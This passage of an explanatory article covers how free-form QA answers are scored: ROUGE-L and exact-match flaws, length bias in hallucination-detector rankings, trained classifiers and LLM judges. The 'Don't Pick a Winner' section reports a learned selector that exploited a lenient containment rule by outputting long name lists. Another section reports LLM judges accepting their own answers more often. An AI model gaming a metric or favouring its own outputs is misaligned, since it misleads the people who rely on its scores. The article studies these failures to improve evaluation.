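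Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so the link between length and errors isn't only an artefact of ROUGE-L. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral with judge labels, close to semantic entropy's 0.732 and better than the other five detectors. For Llama it reached 0.721, behind four of the six detectors. A new detector should therefore have to beat answer length, whichever labels researchers use.

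The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding facts. AUROC rose with every repetition on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

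ROUGE-L's formula suggests why. If the gold answer is one word and a correct answer has three, ROUGE-L is 2 · 1/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and the answer passes at a threshold of 0.3. Repeating the answer once doubles its length to six words, so the score drops to 2/7, or 0.29, and the answer fails. After four repetitions, only an answer that was originally one word long can pass, so the labels depend almost entirely on length. This assumes that the researchers relabelled the repeated answers, which they do not state explicitly.

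They also don't name the detector. Its starting values match perplexity's on NQ-Open and TriviaQA, but its starting value on SQuAD is 0.842, while perplexity scored 0.516 there in the main results. The experiment shows that repetition can raise a detector's AUROC, but it doesn't show which detectors are vulnerable.

#### ROUGE-L did better than several newer metrics

The researchers also tested whether other metrics would give better labels. They used AUROC again, this time to measure how well each metric's scores separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks.

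| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.933 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

ROUGE came first in three of the four columns, even though UniEval, SummaC and BERTScore all use trained language models to compare texts. Replacing word overlap with a newer metric therefore doesn't guarantee better labels. An AUROC of 0.825 means that ROUGE usually scored Mistral's right answers above its wrong ones. Much of the damage to the detector rankings probably came from turning those scores into labels with a fixed threshold of 0.3. That threshold rejected most of the right answers along with the wrong ones.

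### Random errors and shared errors

All labels, including human ones, contain some errors. Santilli and colleagues show that random errors don't change the ranking of detectors on average, but errors related to a detector's own scores can.

Suppose a detector would get an AUROC of *A* with perfect labels. Let *p* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *q* the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares one answer from each group, and there are three possibilities:

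- Both labels are correct, with probability *pq*. The detector orders the pair correctly with probability *A*.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The two answers have swapped places, so the detector appears to succeed with probability 1 − *A*.
- One label is wrong. The pair then consists of two right answers or two wrong ones, and the detector appears to succeed half the time.

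These probabilities hold if the labelling errors are random, meaning that among right answers, and likewise among wrong ones, an error is equally likely whatever suspicion score the detector gave. Adding up the three cases and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5)(*p* + *q* − 1)

The factor (*p* + *q* − 1) depends on the labels and not on the detector, so the detectors keep their order if *p* + *q* is greater than 1, apart from chance variation in small samples. If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, the factor is 0.8. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 then has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.7 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "unbiased" in this case, although their own derivation shows that it moves towards 0.5.

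This formula applies to perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The judge accepted 39.0% of those answers and ROUGE-L accepted 7.8%. If the judge's labels are taken as the truth, 61.0% of the answers were wrong, while ROUGE-L labelled 92.2% wrong, so *q* is at most 61.0/92.2, or 0.66. Since *p* can't exceed 1, the factor is also at most 0.66. Random errors would have reduced perplexity's AUROC from 0.584 to 0.56 or less, and even a perfect detector would have scored no more than 0.83. The observed 0.852 is above both limits, so ROUGE-L's disagreements with the judge were not random with respect to perplexity.

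#### When the detector and the labels depend on length

A metric's errors favour a detector when they fall mainly on answers the detector rates as suspicious. This can happen even when the metric and the detector aren't directly connected, as long as the same property of the answer affects both. Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias, and their main example is answer length.

One widely used detector multiplies together the probabilities the model gave each word, or part of a word, in its answer. Each probability is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for a five-word answer and 0.12 for a twenty-word one. The detector scores the longer answer as much less certain, even though each word has the same probability. Perplexity avoids this effect by averaging over the words.

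A constructed case shows how much reply length can distort the result. Six questions have one-word gold answers, and the wrong replies do not contain them. The suspicion score is the number of words in the reply.

| Words in the reply | Really right? | Label at threshold 0.1 | Label at threshold 0.3 | Label at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | right | right | right |
| 3 | no | wrong | wrong | wrong |
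| 4 | yes | right | right | wrong |
| 9 | yes | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | no | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 12 | yes | right | wrong | wrong |
| **AUROC of length** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.88** | **1.00** |

With the true labels, length is no better than guessing. At a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, its AUROC is 0.88, because both mislabelled replies are long. At 0.5, which several earlier studies used, length looks like a perfect detector. The replies and their suspicion scores do not change, so a researcher could reach any of these conclusions by choosing a different threshold. The lowest threshold gives the correct labels here only because the wrong replies share no words with the gold answers. With longer gold answers, it would accept many false replies.

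#### Does this happen in practice?

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four benchmarks and four language models (Falcon 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B). They prompted the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, then labelled the answers in seven ways, ranging from word overlap to LLM judges.

When results were averaged over all the models and benchmarks, the ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Multiplied word probabilities, perplexity and detectors trained on labelled answers changed rank the most. Answer length was competitive with proper detectors when the labels came from word overlap or metrics that compare numerical representations of the texts, but it ranked last when the labels came from a prompted LLM judge or AlignScore.

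Of the labelling methods, the prompted judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall agreed best with people on the 450 human-rated answers. These three also ranked the detectors more similarly to one another than the other methods did, as we would expect if they make fewer errors and those errors are mostly unrelated to the detectors.

The result for length conflicts somewhat with *The Illusion of Progress*, where length remained a competitive detector when scored against judge labels. The instructions may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, which probably made answers more uniform in length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral often ignored a request to be brief, and its wrong answers were longer. How much length reveals about errors therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the model, so researchers should measure it each time.

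Length is only one possible shared cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words could be another, since they make a model less certain and reduce overlap with the gold answer. An LLM judge can also share a bias with a detector, especially if both use the same language model. The researchers recommend LLM judges because the judges make fewer errors, but advise checking each one against human labels before using it on a new task.

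Labelling errors are still a concern in newer work on systems that answer from retrieved documents. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that noisy labels hindered detection and that a basic LLM judge was competitive with leading detectors. Its benchmark includes three sets of deliberately noisy labels whose errors depend on the answer, so researchers can study errors that aren't purely random.

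### A selector that learned to exploit containment match

A scoring rule can distort a comparison even more when a system trains on it, because training pushes the system towards answers the rule wrongly accepts. The learned selector in *Don't Pick a Winner* came to favour long lists of names for this reason. The evaluation could not reveal the problem because it used the same containment rule as the training labels.

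The benchmark's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. An answer that changes from right to wrong therefore lowers the score twice, by reducing the first percentage and raising the second. The system's drop from 48.9 to 19.2 under a strict rule corresponds to about 15% of all answers changing from right to wrong.

Competing methods' scores changed by only a few points, so the lenient rule, containment match, could also change the ranking. In the paper's final results, which use strict scoring, the best competing method scored 29.4 and a single call to the model scored 22.6. If those figures are comparable with the earlier ones, containment match made a system that did worse than a single call look like the best.

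The researchers then shortened long candidates before passing them to the selector, replaced the training labels with strict ones and made some other changes. The revised system scored 45.3 under strict rules, 15.9 points ahead of its best competitor. Retraining this version with the lenient labels did not change its score with Qwen and lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, so lenient labels did little harm once the selector could no longer choose long lists.

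## What can replace or accompany exact match and ROUGE-L?

Exact match and ROUGE-L compare two strings the same way whether someone asked for a year, a name or a reason. The main alternatives use the question as well as the candidate and the gold answer, so they can penalize a wrong year more than a missing "the". They differ in how well they handle paraphrase, how much they cost to run and which answers they get wrong.

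### Giving key phrases more weight

*KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) keeps the ROUGE-L formula but counts some words more than others. It uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained to find the short answer inside a full sentence, given the question. Each word's weight is the model's estimate of how likely that word is to belong to the short answer. Precision is the total weight of the words in the longest common subsequence (LCS), divided by the total weight of the candidate's words. Recall divides the same sum by the total weight of the gold answer's words.

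In one example from Lee and colleagues, the question is how many steps a hypothesis test involves. The gold answer is "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test", and a system answered "There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test". The texts have eight and nine words and an LCS of six, so balanced ROUGE-L is 12/17, or 0.71. If "four" and "seven" each have a weight of 0.9 and every other word has 0.02, the texts have total weights of 1.04 and 1.06, the LCS has a weight of 0.12, and the score drops to 2 · 0.12/(1.04 + 1.06) = 0.11. With the model's real weights, they report a drop from 0.713 to 0.127. (The 0.713 fits the formula with β = 1.2, the setting in Vedantam's program.) Human raters gave the answer 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

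The table shows the Pearson correlations of the plain and weighted scores with human ratings on four benchmarks. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line. AVSD contains questions about videos.

| Benchmark | Average words in an answer | ROUGE-L | Weighted ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 16.6 | 0.309 | 0.698 |
| AVSD | 9.4 | 0.585 | 0.712 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.7 | 0.707 | 0.774 |
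| SemEval | 2.5 | 0.566 | 0.742 |

Weighting helped most on MS MARCO, where the gold answers are whole sentences and contain many words that don't matter. Some of that gain came from training on MS MARCO itself. When the researchers left it out of the training data, the correlation on MS MARCO was 0.598, still nearly twice that of plain ROUGE-L.

Weighted ROUGE-L still compares words, though, and it can make the problem with synonyms worse. If "rose" carries most of the weight in "the price rose by 12 percent", then an answer with "climbed" is penalized as much as one with "fell", and both score lower than under plain ROUGE-L. Weights can also end up on the wrong words. Lee and colleagues examined 100 answers for which scores from a weighted version of BERTScore differed most from human judgments. Of these, 51 answered numerical questions, and in ten cases the model had put too much weight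 on a unit such as "million" or "years". Another 31 answered questions asking for a description, which often has no single key phrase.

### Classifiers trained on human verdicts

BEM, the scorer that Bulian and colleagues trained on their human ratings, is also a version of BERT and doesn't count shared words. It takes the candidate, the gold answer and the question, and outputs the probability that the candidate could replace the gold answer. The table gives its agreement with people on pairs of answers that were not exact matches.

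| Scorer | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 70.9 |
| Token F1, threshold of 0.5 | 76.0 |
| Token F1, tuned threshold | 82.9 |
| BEM | 89.7 |

Exact match rejects all of these pairs by construction, so its 54.7% is the share that people also rejected. Using human labels to choose the F1 threshold closed about half the gap between F1 and BEM. An evaluator limited to a lexical metric can therefore improve it considerably by tuning its threshold on a labelled sample.

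BEM also depends less on having many gold answers. Using all the gold answers instead of one raised its scores for three systems by about 4 points, compared with about 7.5 for token F1. But BEM was no better than F1 at comparing two strong systems, Luke and XLNet. People had judged them almost equally accurate, yet BEM scored Luke 1.03 points higher, a slightly larger gap than F1 gave.

BEM's training data came from systems that copied spans from a passage. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally marks generated answers as correct when they add detail, such as a more precise date or a middle name, even when the available text doesn't support the detail. Chat models often add such details, so BEM is least reliable on the answers for which exact match most needs replacing.

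*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal et al., 2024) takes its standard of correctness from quiz competitions, which have settled disputes over answers for decades. It adapts their guidelines into seven rules, including one that accepts well-known aliases and one that requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. Two small classifiers predict the type of question and the rule that applies. A third classifier uses these predictions, token F1, precision, recall and information about the words themselves to decide whether the candidate is correct.

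How much overlap an answer needs therefore depends on the question. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and "2021" has the same F1 against "Jan 20, 2021". Under the rules, the name is correct but the date is not, because it is less exact than the gold answer, so no single F1 threshold could classify both answers correctly.

PEDANTS is also fast and cheap to run. Li and colleagues report that scoring 10,000 answers took three seconds with exact match, one minute with PEDANTS, and 140 minutes with GPT-4, which cost about $120 at the prices of the time. On four of six benchmarks, PEDANTS ranked all the systems in the same order as people did. Its main weakness is vocabulary: it does not treat "cold" and "chilly" as synonyms, or even "apples" as the plural of "apple". When an answer contains unfamiliar words, PEDANTS does little more than count matches, so it is better suited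 to names and dates than to explanations.

Larger classifiers cover more vocabulary but can confuse related words. Li and colleagues found that BERTScore and a classifier similar to BEM often treated pairs such as "left" and "right", "king" and "queen", or "item A" and "item B" as equivalent. Their underlying models represent such words similarly because they occur in similar contexts. These scorers would be a poor choice for a benchmark like ROPES, where the choice is often between two such options.

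### What does a judge prompt ask?

An LLM judge needs only instructions, not special training. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues gave a model the question, the gold answer and the candidate, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Their prompt did not define "correct", so it was left to the model whether to accept a right answer with a doubtful detail attached.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use a much longer prompt for ListQA, their benchmark of questions with several answers. It extends the grading instructions of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and covers one list item at a time. After some examples of right and wrong answers, it sets out rules for the judge:

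- Accept any wording that contains the important information in the gold answer and doesn't contradict it.
- Reject an answer with claims that the gold answer can't confirm.
- Require a number to be right to the last significant figure of the gold answer. If that is "120k", then "124k" is correct and "113k" is not.
- Ignore omissions that the question makes up for. If it asks for a city, "San Francisco" is as good as "San Francisco, California".
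- Ignore misspelled names if it is clear who the person is.
- Reply with a single letter, for correct or incorrect.

Even these instructions are inconsistent. One example accepts "Malia Obama" with a date of birth added, although the gold answer is only the name, but another rejects the correct American football team and dates because the reply adds the number of Super Bowl wins and other statistics. The prompt also accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the gold answer is 1.73, which breaks its own rule about numbers. A judge can follow such instructions and still have to guess. Evaluators should therefore check a prompt's examples against its rules before using it.

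### How well do judges agree with people?

For ListQA, people graded 3,313 list items from the answers of three recent models. An LLM judge, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, matched the human grades on 92.8% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.793. A rule that accepts every item with a ROUGE-1 score of at least 0.5 matched them on 89.3%, with a kappa of 0.735. The judge made about 240 errors and the ROUGE rule about 355. That is a third fewer, but a modest gain for the compute a large model needs. The items were mostly names, dates and titles, which leave little room for paraphrase, so the gain could well be larger on free-form answers.

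The overall agreement also hides a large difference between simple and complex lists. Some ListQA questions ask only for names, while others ask for several facts about each item, such as an award's recipient and result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the following scores for its full lists.

| Questions | ROUGE-1 threshold | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Several facts per item | 39.0 | 22.4 |

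The two methods nearly agree on plain lists, but the ROUGE threshold gives much higher scores on complex ones. An item with one wrong fact can still share more than half its words with the gold item and pass. On the complex questions in the graded sample, human graders gave an average score of 18.5, which supports the judge's average of 16.0.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on answers that require expert knowledge. Five language models filled in the blanks on German medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges, who could all see the gold answer, marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The researchers compared each judge with the physicians' majority verdict on 200 questions that all ten physicians rated. As a human benchmark, they compared each physician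 with the majority of the other nine.

| Rater | Kappa | Same verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 0.709 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2 |

The best judge agreed with the majority about as well as a typical physician did. The weakest judge disagreed with the majority on nearly a third of the answers. Combining judges did not help, since the best group of five had a kappa of 0.695, practically the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

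Small judges did much better on ListQA. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored one model's answers with Qwen 3.5 4B, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.972 with the 120B judge's. They did not check the small judge against human judgments. The tasks also differ. Deciding whether "NE Patriots" means "New England Patriots" takes little knowledge, while a judge of medical answers may have to decide whether an unfamiliar term names the same condition. The newer Qwen judge was also a reasoning model, whereas Philipp and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum. It is therefore hard to tell from a judge's size alone whether it is good enough for a particular benchmark.

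Changing the judge can also move scores by more than the gap between systems. On ListQA, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 with the standard judge and 36.2 with Qwen 3.5 27B as the judge. That 1.6-point difference is larger than the 1.1-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 (33.9) and Claude Opus 4.7 (35.0) with the standard judge, so scoring these three models with different judges could change their ranking.

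Variation between runs of the same judge is a smaller problem. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored three models five times each, and no model's average varied by more than 0.2 points on a scale of 100. But 10 to 14% of the questions got a different score in at least one run, so averages are more reliable than scores for single answers.

### Where judges go wrong

#### Unsupported detail

Kamalloo and colleagues ran automatic scorers on the 47 long InstructGPT answers that people had rejected and that contained untraceable claims. InstructGPT, used as a judge, accepted 30 of them, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. These models are outdated, but their errors show why long answers are risky to grade. A judge given only a short gold answer can check the additional claims only against its own memory.

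The errors also distorted the comparison between the two versions of InstructGPT. People found the version with examples in its prompt slightly more accurate, but the InstructGPT judge scored it 9.3 points lower than the other version because the judge overrated the long answers and underrated the short ones.

Judges also reject good answers. Of the 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected, InstructGPT rejected 149, GPT-4 137 and BEM 217. All three did about as badly as exact match when the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong. A judge that relies on a wrong gold answer will reject the right answer, however well it handles paraphrase.

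Li and colleagues describe a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written about in a 19th-century encyclopedia-style entry. The official answer was Moscow, but the show's experts also accepted Saint Petersburg, which was the Russian capital at the time. None of the automatic scorers in the study accepted Saint Petersburg, because doing so would have required detecting that the gold answer was incomplete.

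#### Different standards of precision

The same study found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted vague answers, such as "2018" when the gold answer was "March 25, 2018". Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically to evaluate text, mainly long answers, rejected "No." because the gold answer was "No", without the full stop. Yet it sometimes treated "Yes" and "No" as equivalent.

Running exact match first and sending only the remaining answers to the judge is an easy way to avoid many of these errors. This would also help BEM, which rejected "P-A-D-A-W-A-N." when the gold answer was "Padawan", although the two match after normalisation.

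#### Judges that grade their own answers

Five of the judges in the German study had also answered the questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each one's verdicts on its own answers with those of judges from other model families. Four accepted their own answers more often than the other judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted its own 4.4 points less often. Judges also favoured answers from a related model in five of six comparisons.

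This looks like a preference for familiar answers, but it could also be general leniency, since a judge that accepts more answers from every system would also accept more of its own answers than other judges do. To separate the two, an evaluator could compare the judge's verdicts with human ones and check whether it is more lenient towards its own answers than towards other systems' answers. Until that is checked, it is safer not to let a model grade a comparison that includes itself or a closely related model.

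#### Judges that never say they are unsure

Physicians abstained more often on difficult questions, with a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest group and 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and two of the best never did, although the instructions allowed it. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a judge's abstentions to identify the answers that need a human check.

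Tran's second preregistration, a plan fixed before the experiment, included an LLM judge and a minimum standard it had to meet. The judge fell short, so containment match remained the main scorer despite its trouble with negation. This was reasonable because readers can check the results for that known fault, whereas nobody has described the judge's errors.

### When is exact match good enough?

Exact match is a sensible choice when the answer has a fixed form. It takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and doesn't rely on a judge model that a company might update. Anyone can check a verdict by comparing the two strings. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, so its score is usually a lower bound on accuracy, which is also how Bulian and colleagues describe it. However, a lower bound doesn't settle which system is better, as InstructGPT's misleadingly low exact match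 scores showed.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReCoQA* for using exact match on questions about Chinese property. A typical question asks for housing complexes within a certain price range and travel time. The system has to query a database and a map service, and the answer is a number, a name or a list of names. Exact match requires all the right items and no others. The researchers also used GPT-OSS-120B as a judge to score the answers of four models.

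| Model | Exact match | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 82.60 | 82.29 |
| GLM4.5-Air | 73.36 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.89 | 69.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.07 | 66.84 |

The scores never differ by more than 0.31 points, and the models rank in the same order. When Zhang and colleagues read the verdicts, they found that the judge had rejected correct lists because the items were in a different order, and had accepted lists as answers to "how many" questions, which call for a number. They concluded that exact match was the more reliable metric for their benchmark.

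Because the judge made errors in both directions, the close averages don't show that the two methods agreed on individual answers. If a judge wrongly rejects 20 answers in a thousand and wrongly accepts 18 others, its average is off by only 0.2 points, even though 38 of its verdicts are wrong. A different system might make more of one kind of mistake, and the averages would then be further apart.

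The result also depends on the form of the answers. ReCoQA's answers are database items, which leave little to paraphrase, so the result doesn't justify using exact match for questions such as why Cam cut the pizza with a knife.

### A procedure for scoring free-form answers

Evaluators should decide what form the answer will take before running any system. If the question has a short answer, they can let the system explain its answer freely but ask it to finish with a line such as "Answer: 1813", and score only that line. They should count missing or unreadable final lines separately, because these are failures to follow the format and not necessarily wrong answers. If the explanation itself is the answer, as with most why-questions, evaluators should write down what a correct one must contain. The rules should also cover extra detail, approximate numbers and partial answers, so that human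 raters and an LLM judge apply the same standard.

The next step is for people to label a random sample of answers from every system, without seeing which system wrote each answer or how the automatic scorers rated it. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, since their agreement gives an idea of how well any scorer could do. Labeling only the answers on which two scorers disagree is a good way to find errors, but it exaggerates how common they are unless the evaluator weights the sample to match the full set.

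Then compare each scorer with the human labels, one system at a time, and keep wrongly accepted answers apart from wrongly rejected ones. Decide beforehand how many errors of each kind would be acceptable. Suppose people label 200 answers from each of two systems, and a scorer gives these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to people | 120 of 200 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
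| Right answers accepted | 108 of 120 (90%) | 91 of 130 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Score | 55% | 49% |

The scorer puts A ahead because it rejects more of B's right answers. A simple correction is possible if the sample is representative. Rearranging the formula that links a system's score to its true accuracy *a* and to the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, *r* and *w*, gives

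*a* = (score − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

If A scores 56% on the full benchmark and B scores 50%, A's corrected accuracy is (0.56 − 0.025)/(0.90 − 0.025) = 61% and B's is (0.50 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 67%.

This still doesn't prove that B is better. With 200 labels per system, the 5-point gap between 60% and 65% is about one standard error, the typical amount of chance variation. It would take roughly 750 labels per system for that gap to reach two standard errors, or fewer if both systems answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. But the sample is large enough to show that the scorer's ranking can't be trusted, because the gap between accepting 90% of one system's right answers and 70% of the other's is about four standard errors.

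Answer length is the most likely reason for such a difference, so it helps to compare the average length of each system's answers and check whether the scorer accepts short correct answers more often than long ones. If it does, having every system end its answer with a final line in the same format may solve the problem. If that doesn't work, the alternative is a scorer whose acceptance rate varies less with length.

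Evaluators should also score some answers that are certainly wrong, such as a copy of the question, the gold answer to a different question, a list of several guesses, or a gold answer with one name, number or negation changed. They should include a few faithful paraphrases too, which ought to pass. A language model used as a judge should go through the same tests as ROUGE-L, because it can also give high scores to a list of guesses or a confident sentence with the wrong date.

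Evaluators should report results from more than one scorer. Exact match on the extracted answer is reproducible, and a judge model can credit correct answers that are worded differently from the gold answers. Evaluators should also publish the human labels, the normalisation rules, the ROUGE settings and thresholds, and the judge's exact version and prompt. If two scorers rank the systems differently, evaluators should read the answers on which they disagree before naming a winner.
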